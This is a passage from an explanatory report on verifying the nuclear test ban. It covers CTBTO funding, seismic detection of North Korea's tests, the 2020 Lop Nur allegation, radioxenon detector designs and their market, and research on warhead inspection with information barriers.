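The hydroacoustic stations show how expensive maintenance can be. All eleven are certified, yet they delivered only 84.5 percent of their data in 2024. The underwater cable at the Diego Garcia station, in the Indian Ocean, needs repair. In 2025 the CTBTO prepared for a repair planned for 2026 by testing the cable from the shore, ordering a new section and inspecting a suitable ship. Its engineers are also developing a connector that would let a crew replace one underwater part without disturbing the rest.

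Auxiliary seismic stations have the lowest data availability of all, mainly because of how their costs are divided. The CTBTO pays to authenticate and transmit their data, while the host country pays for everything else. Developing countries struggle with this unless the station also belongs to another network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have been helping. In 2025 two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan started working again.

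### Unpaid contributions

Members pay for the CTBTO through assessed contributions, the share of the budget that it bills each of them every year, but it has few ways to make them pay. In May 2007 The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States, whose share was nearly a quarter of the budget, had run up $38 million in unpaid bills since 2002 and had just lost its vote. The organization warned that it could not complete the network without the money. The warning proved too pessimistic in the short run, because the network grew fastest in those years.

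The latest shortfall comes at a worse time, when much of the equipment needs replacing. By the end of 2024, the CTBTO had collected 95.4 percent of that year's dollar contributions and 93.4 percent of its euro contributions. By the end of 2025, it had collected only 84.3 and 83.5 percent of that year's. If the bills added up to the budget, about $22 million was unpaid. Only 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full. CTBTO figures don't show who owed the most, but most members' shares are tiny, so a fall this large probably means at least one big contributor paid late or only in part.

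Members had also agreed to hold the budget for 2026 and 2027 at the same nominal level. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a frozen budget of $139.3 million loses about $4 million in purchasing power in the first year. To soften the effect, governments let the CTBTO keep $12.4 million of a surplus it could have returned to them, and $9.9 million of that went to maintaining the stations.

Collection had improved only slightly by May 2026. In June the European Union, in its *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session* (2026), asked the CTBTO to keep sharing its contingency plans, and members had still not agreed on an updated budget for 2027. In August the EU again urged governments to pay their arrears. The EU has given more than €36 million in voluntary contributions since 2006, which is only about a quarter of one year's budget.

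Civil uses of the network bring in far less money than it takes to run its 321 stations. The stations detect undersea earthquakes quickly, and 22 countries have agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings. Scientists have used the recordings to study whales, the climate and the January 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga. At the end of 2025, the CTBTO had 28 active contracts that gave researchers free access to data, with 60 users in 13 countries. These uses probably make it easier for a government to justify hosting a station or paying its contribution.

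### North Korea's six tests

North Korea is the only country that has declared a nuclear test this century. The IMS detected all six of its explosions, as the figures from Pérez Campos show:

| Date | Magnitude | Stations that detected it | Area of uncertainty (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | 880 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | 265 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | 181 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 102 | 193 |
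| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 108 | 153 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 134 | 109 |

The last column gives the area of an ellipse that probably contains the site of the explosion, A = πab, where a and b are half its length and half its width. For the 2006 test, a was 20.6 kilometres and b was 13.6 kilometres, giving an area of about 880 square kilometres. Even this was smaller than the 1,000 square kilometres that the treaty would let inspectors search.

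The location estimates became more precise partly because the explosions became larger and partly because the network grew. The tests of February 2013 and January 2016 were almost the same size, so comparing them helps separate the two effects. The network gained 15 facilities between the tests, but the uncertainty in location hardly changed. A few more stations elsewhere made little difference for a site that the network already covered well.

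To get from magnitude to yield, seismologists can use a formula for explosions in the hard rock of the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan:

m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. It gives about 0.3 kilotons for the first North Korean test and about 145 for the last. The true yields may differ a good deal, because the rock and the depth of the explosions were different, but the network clearly detected a test well below one kiloton when it was only half built.

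The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, which is strong evidence that the system works. But North Korea was an easy case because it tested repeatedly at one site and announced the results. These detections do not show how often the network would miss a test that a government was trying to conceal.

### The Senate vote and the problem of small tests

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty, with 48 senators in favor and 51 against. Ratification needed 67 votes. Opponents argued that a country could cheat by keeping its tests small or muffling them in an underground cavity, and so gain an advantage over the United States, which would obey the rules. Supporters replied that such small tests would have little military use. The CTBTO had not yet certified any monitoring stations, so senators had to judge the network from its plans.

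The network built since then partly overcomes the objection. The CTBTO says it can now identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. American calculations in 1958 found that identifying one-kiloton explosions, twice that size, would require about 650 control posts. But the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and no network can verify a total ban from a distance.

The risk from undetected tests depends on what a state could learn from them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, summarizes the National Research Council's 2012 findings on this question. Explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons. With explosions between 100 tons and one kiloton, a state could also work on better ways of compressing the nuclear material. An experienced nuclear power would learn more from such tests than a beginner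 and could probably hide them better.

Muffling is less effective in hard rock than in salt. The council estimated that a cavity in rock would make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, compared with 70 times in the American salt-dome experiment. It added that a tester would find it hard to predict how well the muffling would work. A government that relied on muffling would therefore run a considerable risk of getting caught.

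### The signals of 22 June 2020

On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The same day, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that its network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO 2025), a claim he had to make more precise within four months.

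On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Geneva disarmament conference that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had muffled its tests to hide them. He also said China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own testing.

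Floyd first said that the network had detected no event on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese foreign policy institute, presents the two statements side by side. They are consistent, because a network can detect a tremor without being able to identify its cause, but each side in the dispute could quote from them to support its position.

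In its second statement, the CTBTO (2026) said it can identify explosions above 500 tons. These events were far smaller, and it said the data alone could not establish their cause. An American official put the magnitude at 2.75. By the formula for hard rock, a 500-ton explosion has a magnitude of about 4.2, so it would move the ground roughly 30 times as much as a magnitude 2.75 event.

The same formula gives a yield of about five tons for magnitude 2.75. If a rock cavity made the explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, the real yield would have been 100 to 200 tons. The formula comes from much larger tests and could easily be wrong by a factor of several at this size. Still, the rough result shows that the American account is physically possible, though not that it is more likely than an earthquake.

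The evidence came from one seismic station, PS23 in Kazakhstan, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, but a single station cannot locate a weak signal precisely. NORSAR found one small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's former test site. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Explosions typically produce this pattern, but an earthquake can look the same from one station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. A seismologist interviewed by NPR (2026) also thought the event could have been natural.

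Analysts have a more sensitive method for old test sites. They compare a new recording x with the recording y of a known explosion at the same place:

C = Σ x_i y_i / √(Σ x_i² × Σ y_i²)

If C is close to 1, the two waves have nearly the same shape and probably came from the same kind of source in almost the same spot. Liang cites two Livermore specialists who wrote in 2020 that this method could reveal explosions of a few tons or less at known sites. But the match gets worse as the sources get farther apart, and a cavity would change the signal further. The method would therefore be least reliable against a tester who had dug a new chamber for the test.

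Recordings from closer stations would have helped. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that the State Department accused China in 2020 of blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. That accusation came from the same government that now alleges the test, but it points to a weakness that the count of certified stations does not show, since a country can host a station and still block its data.

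By August 2026, Trump had accused Russia as well as China of nuclear testing, and both had denied it (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Under the treaty, a member could ask China for an explanation and then request an inspection of the area around Lop Nur. But inspections can't take place until nine more countries ratify the treaty, including China and the United States.

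## Xenon detectors for underground tests

Even a perfect seismic record of the June 2020 event in China could not have proved that it was nuclear, because a large chemical explosion moves the ground in much the same way as a nuclear one. Proof requires detecting the products of fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei, but a well-buried test traps nearly all of them underground.

Xenon is a noble gas, so it does not react with the rock and can seep to the surface through cracks. Fission also makes a lot of it, with 6 to 7 percent of fissions leading to the radioactive isotope xenon-133. Auer, Kumberg and colleagues explain in *Ten Years of Development of Equipment for Measurement of Atmospheric Radioactive Xenon* why other gases work less well. Fission yields about 20 times less krypton-85, and the air already contains a lot of it. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons hit calcium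 in the rock, is rare in ordinary air but very hard to measure. In 2010, only one laboratory in the world, in Bern, routinely measured it in environmental samples.

As early as 1944, American aircraft searched for xenon over Germany as a sign of nuclear reactors. Reactor operators also have to monitor the xenon they release, but they can measure it at the plant, before it disperses. Only a government or organization looking for distant secret tests needs an instrument that can detect xenon a thousand kilometres away.

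### From air to a count

The CTBTO requires its xenon systems to detect one millibecquerel of xenon-133 per cubic metre of air. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, so this is about one decay every 17 minutes in each cubic metre. Auer and colleagues estimate that a one-kiloton underground test might release 100 trillion becquerels. By the time the gas had travelled 1,000 kilometres, the typical distance between stations, its concentration would be between 0.1 and 1,000 millibecquerels per cubic metre. The required sensitivity covers all but the bottom of that range.

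A xenon system first pumps dried air through activated charcoal, which holds xenon more strongly than nitrogen or oxygen. It then heats the charcoal to between 250 and 300 °C and flushes out the xenon with helium or nitrogen. More traps remove water, carbon dioxide and radon. Radon, a natural radioactive gas, is the most troublesome because its activity in air is typically about 10,000 times that of xenon-133 at the detection limit.

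The system also measures how much ordinary, stable xenon it has collected. Air always contains 0.087 cubic centimetres of xenon per cubic metre, so this shows how much air the sample represents. The concentration of a radioactive isotope is

C = A × 0.087 / V

where A is the isotope's activity in the sample in becquerels and V the volume of xenon in cubic centimetres. Fifteen cubic metres of air contain about 1.3 cubic centimetres of xenon. If that sample has an activity of 0.015 becquerels, C is 0.001 becquerels per cubic metre, exactly the required limit. The detector then has to recognize a source that decays about once every 67 seconds.

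Most of the designs do this by detecting two signals at once. A decaying xenon nucleus often emits an electron and a gamma ray or X-ray at almost the same moment. The gas sits in a hollow plastic cell that gives off light when an electron hits it, and a sodium iodide crystal around the cell detects the rays. The electronics count a decay only if the cell and the crystal respond together, which excludes most background radiation. The energies of the two signals help to identify the isotope. About 5 percent of the xenon can soak into the plastic, so operators have to measure the empty cell before each new sample.

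### Telling a test from a reactor

Reactors make xenon too, so finding it is not enough. The systems therefore measure four isotopes that decay at different rates. The activity remaining after a time t is

A(t) = A_0 × 2^(−t/h)

where A_0 is the starting activity and h the half-life. The table starts with 1,000 becquerels of each isotope:

| Isotope | Half-life | After 3 days | After 14 days | After 55 days |
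|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | 4 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Xenon-133m | 2.19 days | 390 | 12 | almost 0 |
| Xenon-133 | 5.24 days | 670 | 160 | 0.7 |
| Xenon-131m | 11.84 days | 840 | 440 | 40 |

After 55 days, or 10.5 half-lives, about one part in 1,440 of the xenon-133 remains. Xenon-131m decays more slowly, so its ratio to xenon-133 rises about 58-fold over that time, and analysts can use the ratio to estimate when the fission happened. Radioactive iodine from the explosion complicates the calculation because it keeps producing new xenon.

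Isotope ratios can also point to the kind of source. A reactor runs for months, which lets the longer-lived isotopes build up, while an explosion produces all the isotopes at once. According to *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes by Absorption*, the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 can be 10,000 times higher after an underground explosion than in a release from a reactor. But almost all the xenon-135 decays within a few days, often before the gas reaches a station.

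In 2000, instruments in Freiburg, Germany, measured a ratio of nearly 10 in ordinary air. Scientists had long thought that only an explosion could produce such a high ratio, but the other isotopes suggested a power reactor starting up. Auer and colleagues conclude that one ratio is not enough. For the most reliable evidence, analysts need measurements of more than two isotopes, the station's past readings, and a calculation of where the air came from.

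### Four designs and a test in Freiburg

Before the treaty, measuring xenon was a job for experts in a laboratory. The new network needed machines that could run unattended at remote sites and report within 48 hours of starting a sample. Four government-backed institutes each developed one within a few years:

| System | Developer | How it traps xenon | How it counts decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAUNA | Swedish Defence Research Agency | A large amount of charcoal, slightly cooled | Electrons and rays together |
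| ARSA | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, United States | Charcoal below −100 °C | Electrons and rays together |
| SPALAX | French Atomic Energy Commission | A membrane that enriches the xenon, then uncooled charcoal | Gamma rays and X-rays, with a germanium detector |
| ARIX | Khlopin Radium Institute, Russia | Charcoal below −100 °C | Gamma rays and X-rays that coincide with an electron |

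The French machine took in about 80 cubic metres of air a day, far more than the required 10. Its germanium detector measured gamma-ray energies precisely and did not retain xenon from earlier samples, but it was less sensitive to xenon-131m and xenon-133m.

The CTBTO began a comparison programme in 1999, and the four systems ran side by side at Germany's radiation protection office in Freiburg from October of that year until February 2001. They sampled the city's air, and scientists also injected known mixtures of radioactive xenon. All four met the sensitivity requirement and were accurate to within about 10 to 20 percent. Because the systems had been developed in parallel, the CTBTO had four workable designs and could check each against the others.

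Running the systems in the field was harder. The requirements allow each system at most 15 days of downtime a year. Between July 2004 and July 2008, the systems were down 26 percent of the time, or 95 days a year. Detector cooling, gas processing and software caused most of the early problems. At Schauinsland, a mountain station near Freiburg, a cooling failure stopped the French system for ten months. Spare parts and repair arrangements were not fully in place, so some of the downtime was due to poor support rather than design.

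### What xenon added in North Korea

Two days after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, a mobile SAUNA sampler arrived near the border in South Korea. *Measurements of radioxenon in ground level air in South Korea* (Ringbom, Elmgren and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team collected five samples and sent them to Stockholm. The highest reading was 7.2 millibecquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre. To find out what was normal, the team took another 82 samples at the same place that winter. Their readings averaged 0.24 and never exceeded 0.9.

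Weather models showed that the wind had blown from the test site towards the sampler. Ringbom and colleagues estimated that about 70 trillion becquerels of xenon-133 had escaped, which is 0.7 percent of what a one-kiloton explosion would produce, or about 2 percent for a 0.3-kiloton explosion. The team came from the Swedish and American laboratories that had built two of the four systems, but the winter measurements make their case persuasive. They called xenon the only independent confirmation that the explosion was nuclear. That mattered because the yield was small enough to fake with conventional explosives.

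A CTBTO station at Yellowknife in northern Canada also recorded raised xenon-133 two weeks later, and the CTBTO's models traced it to a possible release from North Korea. Only ten of the 40 planned xenon systems were running at the time, all in test mode, according to the CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*.

The later tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Xenon evidence |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | Clear signal in South Korea, and a weaker one in Canada |
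| May 2009 | None |
| February 2013 | Two isotopes in Japan and Russia, about eight weeks later |
| January 2016 | Raised xenon-133, but no other isotope to confirm the source |
| September 2016 | No confirmed detection |
| September 2017 | Traces of xenon-133 in South Korea |

After the 2013 nuclear test, seismic data reached governments in little more than an hour, but xenon did not reach the station at Takasaki, Japan, until April. According to CTBTO (2013), the isotope ratio pointed to fission more than 50 days earlier, and the test had taken place 55 days before the detection. The organization had not yet ruled out a reactor as the source. In *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014) later judged the test the likely source, but they could not tell whether the bomb had used uranium or plutonium.

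De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2018), in *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*, checked that conclusion by tracing the air backwards with 51 versions of the weather data. The test site was a likely source, but so was an area near the border between China and Mongolia. That area became less likely when they set most of the low readings to zero, assuming these could be civilian xenon. So the 2013 evidence is good, but it depends more on models than the 2006 evidence does.

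The 2017 finding is weaker still. The Korea Post reported a level of 0.43 millibecquerels per cubic metre, less than half the highest normal reading from the winter of 2006–07. Xenon therefore provided strong evidence for only two of the six tests. A well-contained nuclear explosion may release no detectable xenon, so a lack of xenon does not show that an explosion was conventional. Most experts still accepted the 2009 test as nuclear because of its size and because the first test had been nuclear.

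### The medical isotope problem

Factories that make medical isotopes put uranium targets in a reactor for a few days and then dissolve them, which releases xenon. *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon* explains that the short irradiation gives xenon isotope ratios similar to those of an explosion if the gas escapes promptly. A power reactor typically releases 10 million to 100 billion becquerels of xenon-133 a day. An isotope factory can release 1,000 trillion in a few hours, about 14 times the estimated leak from the 2006 test.

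More sensitive detectors do not solve this problem, because they also detect more civilian xenon. *Phase II testing of Xenon International on Mount Schauinsland, Germany* (2023) reports that a new American system found radioactive xenon in 473 of 719 samples during tests there in 2021 and 2022.

One response is to measure normal xenon levels in each region. The European Union has paid for background measurements since 2008. Japan helped to fund two transportable systems that began operating in the north of the country in 2018, and a third began operating in Fukuoka in January 2025. Sweden has an array of five small xenon systems, much closer together than the CTBTO's stations. In *Analysis of two years of data from the Swedish Radioxenon Array*, Ringbom, Aldener and colleagues report that the array produced twice as many samples containing both xenon-131m and xenon-133 as the CTBTO's Stockholm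 station did. Comparing the five sites also helps analysts rule out local sources.

Another response is to keep the gas from escaping. Holding xenon-133 for 30 days before release would cut its activity about 53-fold. Some isotope producers have promised to limit their emissions, and the EU has funded work on a trap for the factories, according to Nuclear Abolition's *EU gives additional funds to promote entry into force*. But the promises are voluntary, and hospitals still need the isotopes. In its report for 2025, the CTBTO still described the world's xenon background as "highly variable".

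### From laboratories to small manufacturers

After the Freiburg experiment, the Swedish and French institutes passed production to private companies. Gammadata, a firm in Uppsala, built SAUNA, and Environnement S.A. built SPALAX. The Khlopin institute continued to supply ARIX itself. ARSA never became a commercial product, although other systems adopted some of its methods.

The American laboratory developed a successor, Xenon International, with the manufacturer Teledyne Brown Engineering. The Department of Energy lists NNSA, the State Department and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency as partners. Private companies thus took over manufacturing, while governments still paid for much of the research.

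Public cost figures are scarce, and they rarely separate the price of a machine from other expenses. According to the National Research Council, the US Energy Department budgeted $3.4 million in 1997 for research on all kinds of radionuclide systems, about 5 percent of its test-ban research budget. Japan later contributed $2.43 million for a mobile xenon system, background measurements, software and some underwater monitoring work, according to CTBTO's *Japan gives US$ 2.43 Million to boost nuclear test detection*. The mobile system presumably cost well under that total.

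The largest published order came from the US Air Force, for its own monitoring network. In April 2020 it gave Teledyne a contract, without competitive bidding, worth up to $40 million for several xenon systems and spare parts (Teledyne Brown Engineering, 2020). Teledyne's announcement did not include the number of systems, so the ceiling is a poor guide to the price of each one.

### One main buyer, few orders

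By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had installed 32 of its 40 planned xenon systems and certified 26. The counts below use slightly different definitions, but they show how the market for new installations slowed:

| Date | Xenon systems | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 10 | Running in test mode |
| October 2008 | 16 | Sending data |
| April 2013 | 30 | In operation |
| December 2025 | 32 | Installed |

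Most of the work now is replacing existing equipment. In 2025 the CTBTO had 14 projects to replace or renovate xenon equipment and installed five newest-generation systems. Karlsson (2025), in *SAUNA III*, counts eight full systems of the latest Swedish model in the field, four of them in the CTBTO's network. His company makes them, so eight is probably close to the total it has delivered.

Such small orders make each system expensive. If developing a model costs F, making each one costs c, and the company sells N of them, it has to charge at least

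p = c + F/N

to recover its costs. Spread over 40 systems, every $10 million of development adds $250,000 to the price of each. If three companies each spend $10 million on a design and split the orders equally, the addition is $750,000. Competition can push down profits and manufacturing costs, but in a market this small it also means paying for development several times. Governments have hidden much of that expense from the CTBTO by funding the original designs through their own laboratories.

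They also help keep suppliers in business. Germany uses small SAUNA units in a national network, and Brander, Bollhöfer and colleagues, in *What's new in the German Radioxenon Network*, are considering where to put more. Karlsson reports other customers in Europe and the Middle East. These orders give manufacturers some income when the CTBTO is not buying, but they come from the same small field of nuclear monitoring.

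Having several approved designs protects the CTBTO if one supplier fails or its government withdraws support. But the choice is narrower at an individual station, where the manufacturer does the preventive maintenance on its own system. The Swedish company also sells its new model as an easy upgrade from the old one. The United States has relied on single suppliers for running stations too. CBRNE Central, a trade news site, reported that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency intended to hire General Dynamics without competition to run and renew American radionuclide stations, including four xenon systems.

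Certifying and upgrading detectors takes a long time. The French system at Schauinsland started work in February 2004, but the CTBTO certified it only in 2013, according to Analytik NEWS's *Monitoring the ban on nuclear tests* (2013). *Innovative concept for a major breakthrough in atmospheric radioactive xenon detection* (Le Petit, Cagniant and colleagues, 2013) described a prototype detector for the next SPALAX. Le Petit and colleagues calculated that, with eight-hour samples, the prototype could detect amounts of xenon-131m about 70 times smaller than the existing model could, and amounts of xenon-133m 30 times smaller. They also simulated a release from North Korea and found that samples of less than 12 hours could give a signal up to three times stronger than 24-hour samples, because the xenon is mixed with a smaller amount of clean air. In 2025 the CTBTO was still adapting its software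 for the new generation of SPALAX.

Xenon International moved a little faster. It finished its field test in January 2022, and General Dynamics bought the first commercial unit a year later. O'Mara, Davies and colleagues report in *Initial Operational and Processing Experience for Data from the First Commercial Unit* that it was not delivered until May 2024. The first unit in the CTBTO's network went to the station in Charlottesville, Virginia, in March 2025, more than three years after the field test.

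Some of that delay was useful. While testing the first unit, General Dynamics and the CTBTO found that the analysis software used by national data centres gave wrong values for xenon-133m, and they corrected a similar fault in the CTBTO's own software. Because so few machines are in use, there are few chances to find faults before the next delivery. Karlsson's *Lessons learned SAUNA III* lists worn pumps, corroded drains and software that crashed without an internet connection. It also calls the system the most reliable available, but that is a manufacturer's claim about its own product, and the list of faults is more informative.

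The market could double if the CTBTO put xenon equipment at all 80 radionuclide stations instead of 40. The treaty leaves that decision to the first annual conference of its members after it enters into force, so manufacturers can't know whether or when those orders will come.

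## Warhead inspection research at national laboratories

A xenon detector searches for evidence that a government wants to hide, whereas in a warhead inspection the government presents the evidence itself. It shows a sealed container to a foreign inspector and says that it is about to dismantle the nuclear warhead inside. The inspector has to rule out that the container holds a dummy while the real warhead is stored elsewhere. Opening the container would settle the matter, but it would also show the inspector how the warhead works.

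The owner of a warhead does not want inspectors to learn its design, and the law forbids many inspectors from learning it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, prohibits the five nuclear powers it recognizes from helping any other state make nuclear weapons. An inspector from a country without such weapons, or from the IAEA, therefore must not learn the design even if the owner is willing to share it.

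Treaties between Washington and Moscow avoided the problem by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and fairly easy to count. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the negotiators mainly wanted to prevent a surprise attack, in which stored warheads could play no part. The last of these treaties, New START, has expired without a replacement. According to *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), New START inspectors used simple radiation detectors, and only to confirm that there was no radiation source where there should be none.

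A treaty that limited warheads themselves would need a way to confirm that an object is a warhead. Mistakes would also matter more as arsenals shrank. If every country had supposedly given up its nuclear weapons, one or two hidden warheads could be strategically important.

### Attributes, templates and information barriers

Modern warheads contain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which give off gamma rays and neutrons that a detector can pick up from a few metres away. The energies of the gamma rays show which isotopes are present, but a good recording of the radiation contains much more information. American weapons scientists reportedly worked out the general type of a Soviet warhead from the recording that Cochran's team made in the Black Sea in 1989.

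Governments can limit what an inspector learns by agreeing on a few unclassified properties, called attributes, and checking only whether the object has them. For example, the plutonium in American and Russian weapons contains at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. An object with a ratio of 15 passes and one with a ratio of three fails, but the inspector learns only whether the ratio is at least ten.

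Attribute tests reveal little, but they are fairly easy to cheat. If the test also requires at least 2 kilograms of plutonium and the real warhead holds 4, the owner can remove nearly half the plutonium and still pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides agree on the thresholds, the owner knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. Thresholds closer to the real values would catch more cheating but reveal more about the design.

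Inspectors can instead compare the object with a template, a set of measurements from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Suppose the reference warhead gives 500, 300 and 200 counts at three gamma-ray energies, and the two sides allow a difference of 5 percent at each. An object that gives 510, 295 and 204 matches, but one that gives 510, 295 and 150 fails because its third count is 25 percent too low, although it might well pass an attribute test.

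Templates can distinguish one type of warhead from another and reveal missing material. But somebody first has to find a warhead that is certainly genuine, perhaps by choosing one at random from the missiles on duty. The template is also secret, so the two sides need a safe way to store it between inspections.

Both methods normally rely on an information barrier, meaning hardware and procedures that keep the measurements from the inspector. In a typical design, the detector and a computer sit inside a sealed box. The computer checks the readings against the thresholds or the template and turns on a green light for yes or a red light for no. The host's security officials have to satisfy themselves that no other information leaves the box. The inspector has to make sure that the light reflects a genuine measurement, a step that specialists call authentication.

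### Field Test 34

American researchers studied warhead inspection long before any treaty required it. The United States ran Project Cloud Gap from 1963 to 1967. In its last exercise, Field Test 34, researchers asked whether technical measurements could show that nuclear material from a dismantling plant had come from weapons.

Plant describes two findings that still concern researchers. Observers would almost certainly have to learn something about a warhead's design to be confident that they had watched a real one being dismantled. The host also had realistic ways to cheat, including tampering with the equipment. The US government continued this kind of research to support its later negotiations with Moscow, and studied tampering and how to track warheads in more detail.

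### The Trilateral Initiative

After the Cold War, Russia and the United States had plutonium and uranium that their weapons programmes no longer needed. Russia proposed that the IAEA monitor some of it. The monitoring project began at a meeting in Vienna on 17 September 1996 between the Russian atomic energy minister, the US energy secretary and the head of the IAEA, according to a retrospective written at Los Alamos (Nicholas 2023).

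The IAEA was already monitoring 12 tons of American weapons material, but the United States could withdraw it at any time. Under the Trilateral Initiative, material would stay under monitoring indefinitely, and the owners could submit it without changing the secret shapes it had inside weapons. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project from beginning to end, describes the three parties' choices in *The Trilateral Initiative*.

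The parties considered four options. The least ambitious was to accept only unclassified material, and the most ambitious was to track warheads from the time they were removed from their missiles. The parties chose to accept material in classified shapes without trying to establish that the items were warheads or warhead parts. This made the project feasible but left open the question that Field Test 34 was meant to answer.

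The inspectors would ask three questions about each container: whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. A gamma-ray detector would answer the first two. For the third, the designers added a neutron counter. Plutonium-240 often splits spontaneously and releases several neutrons at once, so the rate of these bursts shows how much of it is present. Ignoring rarer isotopes, the total mass of plutonium is then

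M = m_240 × (1 + r)

where m_240 is the mass of plutonium-240 and r is the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which the gamma-ray detector supplies. With 0.2 kilograms of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 15, the container holds 3.2 kilograms of plutonium. The inspector would see neither number, only a light.

The parties also needed to decide how many containers to measure. They assumed, as a working figure, that diverting about 1 percent of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change. If 1 percent of the containers in a large store were fakes, inspectors would have to measure about 300 chosen at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake.

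By the end, the parties had essentially agreed on how to begin at two storage sites, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. They never agreed on an official cost. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew 2021) reports an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year for equipment, inspectors and other expenses. The head of the IAEA had set out five ways to pay for such work, including a voluntary fund and several formulas for sharing the cost among members. He insisted that the funding be reliable and predictable.

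In November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model contract with the IAEA. But both countries had new presidents, and neither government was as interested as its predecessor. The two countries had also signed a separate agreement in 2000 to dispose of 34 tons of plutonium each, which drew attention away from the Trilateral Initiative. A different American team had negotiated that agreement, and the IAEA heard about it only when the talks were nearly over. In September 2002 the parties declared that the initiative had completed its task, but Shea later wrote in a conference summary that the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away."

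In its final report, the working group reported finding no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from carrying out the monitoring. That was true of the method, but authentication of the equipment was still unresolved in 2002, according to Mayhew, who also lists costs and the conditions under which monitoring could end as unresolved. The system worked only for plutonium, because the experts had not had time to develop one for uranium.

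American and Russian scientists were still working on the device, known as the AVNG, seven years after the IAEA's role in the project ended. A Russian nuclear weapons institute built and tested the prototype with Los Alamos and Livermore. It was a large box with red and green lights that disabled itself if anyone opened it in secure mode. The scientists demonstrated it in 2009 and tested it again in 2010, to the satisfaction of Russian security officials.

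### Britain and Norway

Britain became interested in warhead inspection in 1998, when a new Labour government promised to keep the country's nuclear weapons but develop ways to verify cuts in such weapons. Scientists at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads, spent 18 months on a feasibility study. They then took radiation measurements while workers dismantled Chevaline, a retired British warhead.

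American scientists joined them from 2000 and had a rare chance to try their detectors on a warhead from another country's arsenal. The two governments did not disclose this cooperation until President Obama's second term. Plant attributes some of the secrecy to the Bush administration's dislike of verification that relied on anything other than a country's own intelligence.

In 2007 Britain began researching warhead inspection with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state had worked with a non-nuclear state on this kind of research before, and both governments worried about accidentally breaking the NPT. The Norwegian participants came from the country's defence research establishment, its radiation protection authority, its Institute for Energy Technology and NORSAR. VERTIC, a London research organisation, was an independent observer.

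Norway and the United Kingdom practised inspections in exercises in Norway in 2008 and 2009. The Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state of Torland, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, both fictional countries. The UK government (2010) reported that the June 2009 exercise included the first field test of two information barriers that Norway and the United Kingdom had designed together.

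In December 2010 Norway and the United Kingdom swapped roles and moved to a real Atomic Weapons Establishment site, in an area not involved in dismantling warheads. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), their official account, reports that the inspection went badly. The hosts would not provide plans of the building or explain how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and detector would work. Fire and explosives rules shortened their time inside and made it harder for them to talk to each other. The inspectors left without a clear idea of what happened in the building or how someone might remove material from it.

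The Norwegians learned from this failure that the security obstacles their British colleagues kept mentioning were real. Both countries concluded that inspectors and hosts should agree on detailed procedures long before a visit, because a very cautious host may heavily restrict an improvised visit.

The joint information barrier worked better. It was light, ran on batteries and used ordinary commercial electronics. The team first tested it with substitute materials, then used it in the autumn of 2012 to measure samples of several hundred grams of plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European inspectors present. The team improved the device and tested it again in 2014 on standard plutonium samples. In the laboratory, it could confirm that the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed value.

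The device never measured a warhead, and its designers called it a research tool. The project ended in 2016, when the team published the full design, software and test results online so that others could look for weaknesses. By then, Britain and Norway were cooperating in a larger group.

### Larger exercises

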